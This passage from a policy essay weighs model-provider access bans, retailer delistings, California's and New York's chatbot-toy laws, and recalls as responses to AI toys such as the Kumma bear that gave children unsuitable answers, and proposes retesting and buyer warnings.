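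Most of the benefit of an access ban has to come from what changes during the interruption, because a short interruption prevents little harm by itself. If Kumma had been silent for all ten days of its sales pause and then behaved exactly as before, the ban would have prevented less than 3% of a year's harm.

The formula leaves out some effects that could matter. A ban could increase harm if families whose toys stop working buy worse ones, or reduce it if other developers behave better for fear of being banned. The formula also treats harm as one quantity, although a toy bear might become safer on sexual subjects and more likely to explain how to use matches.

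### What the known cases suggest

Of the four products described earlier that lost access because of what they did, two kept running, Dean.Bot ended, and the fate of the voice-controlled rifle is unknown. That puts *s* between a half and three quarters, though four cases that made the news are a poor guide to other cases.

There is even less evidence on *r*, because PIRG didn't measure how often Kumma gave unsuitable answers on each model. Kumma's better result in 2026 suggests that *r* was below 1 for the bear, at least on the subjects PIRG tested.

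A toy maker that switches providers after a ban enters a market where bad answers are common. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, cites a January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media in which more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children. Testers choose difficult questions, so a child at play would probably hear a smaller share. But a banned maker that copied its competitors could easily end up with a toy as bad as its original.

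Kumma's improvement doesn't show that the ban caused it, since FoloToy faced bad publicity at the same time. Two other toys that PIRG has tested more than once help a little:

| Toy | Public criticism | Known ban by a provider | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Yes | Yes | Much better |
| Miko 3 | Yes | None | Somewhat better |
| Alilo bunny | Yes | None | Failed again |

*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Miko 3 had become less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and that owners could now turn its chatbot off completely. So a maker can improve a toy after criticism without losing access to its AI model. But this fault was much milder than Kumma's and probably easier to fix, and criticism isn't always enough, as Alilo's bunny shows.

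The evidence doesn't include a toy maker that lost access to its model without publicity. Such bans may well exist, but outsiders wouldn't know to test the toys, and the provider can't see what a toy says once the requests stop.

### What Amazon and eBay did

Retailers can act without knowing which model a toy uses. In November 2026, NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. The toy described massacres and gang rape. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reported on November 17 that Walmart, Target and Macy's had agreed to remove it from their online shops after NBC contacted them. Amazon was still selling it that day.

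By November 20, Amazon had joined Walmart and Macy's in pulling products that PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. By December 2, it had removed most AI toys aimed at children. Giella lists Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol among the brands affected. Amazon told PIRG that it requires brands selling AI toys to get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

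On December 4, eBay went further and banned "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", according to a company statement in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The ban is worldwide, while Amazon's removals cover only the United States and Canada, as Verghese pointed out for the campaign group Fairplay in *Breaking News* (2026).

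Both decisions have gaps. Fairplay found that a few toys and AI companions marketed to adults were still on sale on Amazon. A maker might therefore get the same bear back on sale by describing it as a desk companion for adults. FoloToy had given no age range for Kumma when PIRG first tested it.

Amazon also removed good and bad toys together. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards, but Amazon removed its toys along with Alilo's. Amazon's approval process could eventually separate the good toys from the bad, but Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the process would work.

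Nothing changes for families who already own one of these toys unless lost sales force its maker to close the servers. Neither retailer seems to have agreed to the coalition's request to warn existing owners and offer refunds. eBay's ban may at least stop some owners from selling their used toys to new families.

### What California's law covers

California's law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It also prohibits keeping such a toy in order to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. The governor approved the law on September 10, 2026, and it expires on January 1, 2031.

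CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows how the bill's definition of a toy changed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version that covered products for children under 18 but relied on what the manufacturer had designed or intended. The later version covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. By adding "marketed", lawmakers made it harder for a company to sell a toy bear to children while claiming it was meant for someone else.

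The definition of a companion chatbot leaves more room for argument. The chatbot must give human-like responses and be capable of meeting a person's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The statute doesn't define an interaction, which could be one question and answer or a whole afternoon's play. A maker could try to avoid the law by turning off the toy's memory, then turn it back on from the server after the sale.

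The law has a big advantage over an access ban because it applies whichever model the toy uses. A prohibited bear would still be illegal if its maker replaced OpenAI with another provider or ran a downloaded model. But the law doesn't require a recall or stop anyone from using a toy they already own. An owner who sold a prohibited toy after January 1 would appear to be breaking the law, since the ban on selling applies to any person.

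Enforcement depends on lawsuits. People injured by a breach of California's companion chatbot rules could already sue, and violations of the new law fall under the same provision. They can seek a court order, actual or statutory damages, and legal fees, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). A family may struggle to collect from a small maker overseas, but the family could sue a shop in California because the law also covers sellers.

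New York has passed a similar five-year ban, starting on February 22, 2027, on chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). Both laws take effect after Christmas, so shops could legally sell many of these toys in the weeks before the restrictions begin.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the bill treats a toy with filters and parental controls like one with no safeguards, which removes the incentive to compete on safety. An access ban does better on this point because it targets a developer for what its product did. Padilla responds that the toy ban is temporary and gives the state time to work out proper protections. That is reasonable, but makers will have less reason to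 spend money on safer toys for California while they can't sell them there.

### Recalls

A recall is the only one of these measures designed for products people have already bought. In the United States, companies that make, import or sell consumer products must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if they learn that a product may have a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury. The agency usually negotiates a voluntary recall. If a company refuses, the agency can hold a formal hearing and order the company to notify the public and repair the product, replace it or refund its price.

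US recall law was written for physical injuries. A toy bear that tells a five-year-old how to light a match might qualify for a recall, though the agency would have to show that what a toy says can count as a defect. Sexual conversation would be harder to cover. The two senators instead asked the FTC to seek a court order against deceptive marketing of AI toys and to enforce children's privacy law. Neither action would necessarily get owners a refund or stop the toy from talking.

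EU authorities can also order companies to withdraw or recall dangerous products. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a company carrying out a recall must directly contact any affected buyers it can identify. It must normally let buyers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Online marketplaces have two working days to act on an authority's order to remove a dangerous product. New EU toy rules that apply from 2030 will also require makers to consider risks to children's mental health, which is much more relevant to chatbots than physical safety tests are.

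Unlike most toymakers, the maker of an AI toy can repair it from the server. The repair is quick and cheap, but the maker can undo it just as easily, so a recall authority that accepted a server update as a repair would need to test the toy again later.

Some faults don't come from the model. PIRG found in 2026 that one toy took photographs even though a setting meant to prevent this was on. A new language model wouldn't fix that, but a recall or delisting could address the whole product.

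| Measure | Who decides | Effect on new sales | Effect on toys already sold | How a maker might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access ban | The model provider | None, unless the maker stops selling | They lose that provider's answers | Use another model or account |
| Delisting | The retailer | They stop in that shop | None at first | Sell elsewhere, or market the toy to adults |
| California's law | Lawmakers, then the courts | They become illegal in the state | Owners can use them but not sell them | Argue that the toy isn't a companion |
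| Recall | The maker or a safety authority | They normally stop | Owners get a repair, replacement or refund | Reverse a repair made on the server |

The measures mostly make up for each other's weaknesses. A provider could suspend the maker of a dangerous toy on the first day, which would silence the toys already in homes while retailers and regulators decided what to do. Kumma's ban had no such follow-up, and FoloToy decided for itself when the bear was safe enough to sell again.

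### Proposals to make bans hold

Requiring providers to vet developers before giving them access would work much like the product register that OpenAI dropped in 2022. Answering a few questions about the product and its users would take a developer five minutes and help the provider find children's products earlier, but developers could lie in their answers.

Researchers disagree about how much to place such duties on providers and how much on the companies that build with their models. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung write that companies that modify other companies' models are so numerous and varied that regulating each one would be difficult and could hold back innovation. They expect that rules requiring the original developers to reduce the risks will be necessary, and think direct rules for downstream companies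 may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Direct rules are probably easier to apply to toys than to software in general. The senators' search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results, but nearly all such toys have to pass through a retailer, which can ask for documents before listing them. California and New York have already chosen to regulate the makers and sellers.

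A label naming the product's model can become false as soon as the maker edits a settings file. A web page with the current model and the date of the last change would be more useful, provided that someone checked it. Amazon could check it through its new approval process by asking the model provider to confirm that it supplies the toy's model. The provider's answer might have settled the argument over Kumma's GPT-5.1.

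Providers could also reduce *s* by telling each other whom they have banned. If this cut *s* from 0.8 to 0.4 and the replacements were as harmful as the originals, the harm remaining would fall from 80% to 40%. The gain would be smaller if the developers who still switched used downloaded models with fewer safeguards. With *r* at 1.5, the harm remaining would be 60%.

A shared list has serious dangers. The researcher whose account OpenAI closed by mistake for 11 days could have lost access to every major provider. Companies could also use the list against competitors. OpenAI's distrust of Cursor's owner, for instance, doesn't give Anthropic a safety reason to stop supplying Cursor. Any list should therefore include only safety violations and show the evidence for each one, and developers should have a quick way to appeal.

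Independent retesting looks like a better use of effort. Halving *r* has the same effect in the formula as halving *s*, and it doesn't require finding a hidden account. Testers would buy the toy from a shop, repeat the long conversations it failed before, and test it again whenever the maker changed the model. A provider could require the toy to pass before restoring access, and a retailer could require the same before listing it again. The main difficulty is deciding who pays, because a maker that chooses and pays its own tester will prefer a lenient one.

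The families who own a banned toy still need to hear about the ban. The maker can often reach them, since many toys come with an app or an online account, but it also has the most to lose by telling them. Amazon and eBay know who bought a toy through their sites and can email those people whether or not the maker cooperates. A rule could require the provider to tell the main retailers when it bans a toy maker for endangering children, and require the retailers to warn buyers within a few days. Parents could then decide whether to switch the toy off before its maker found another AI model.
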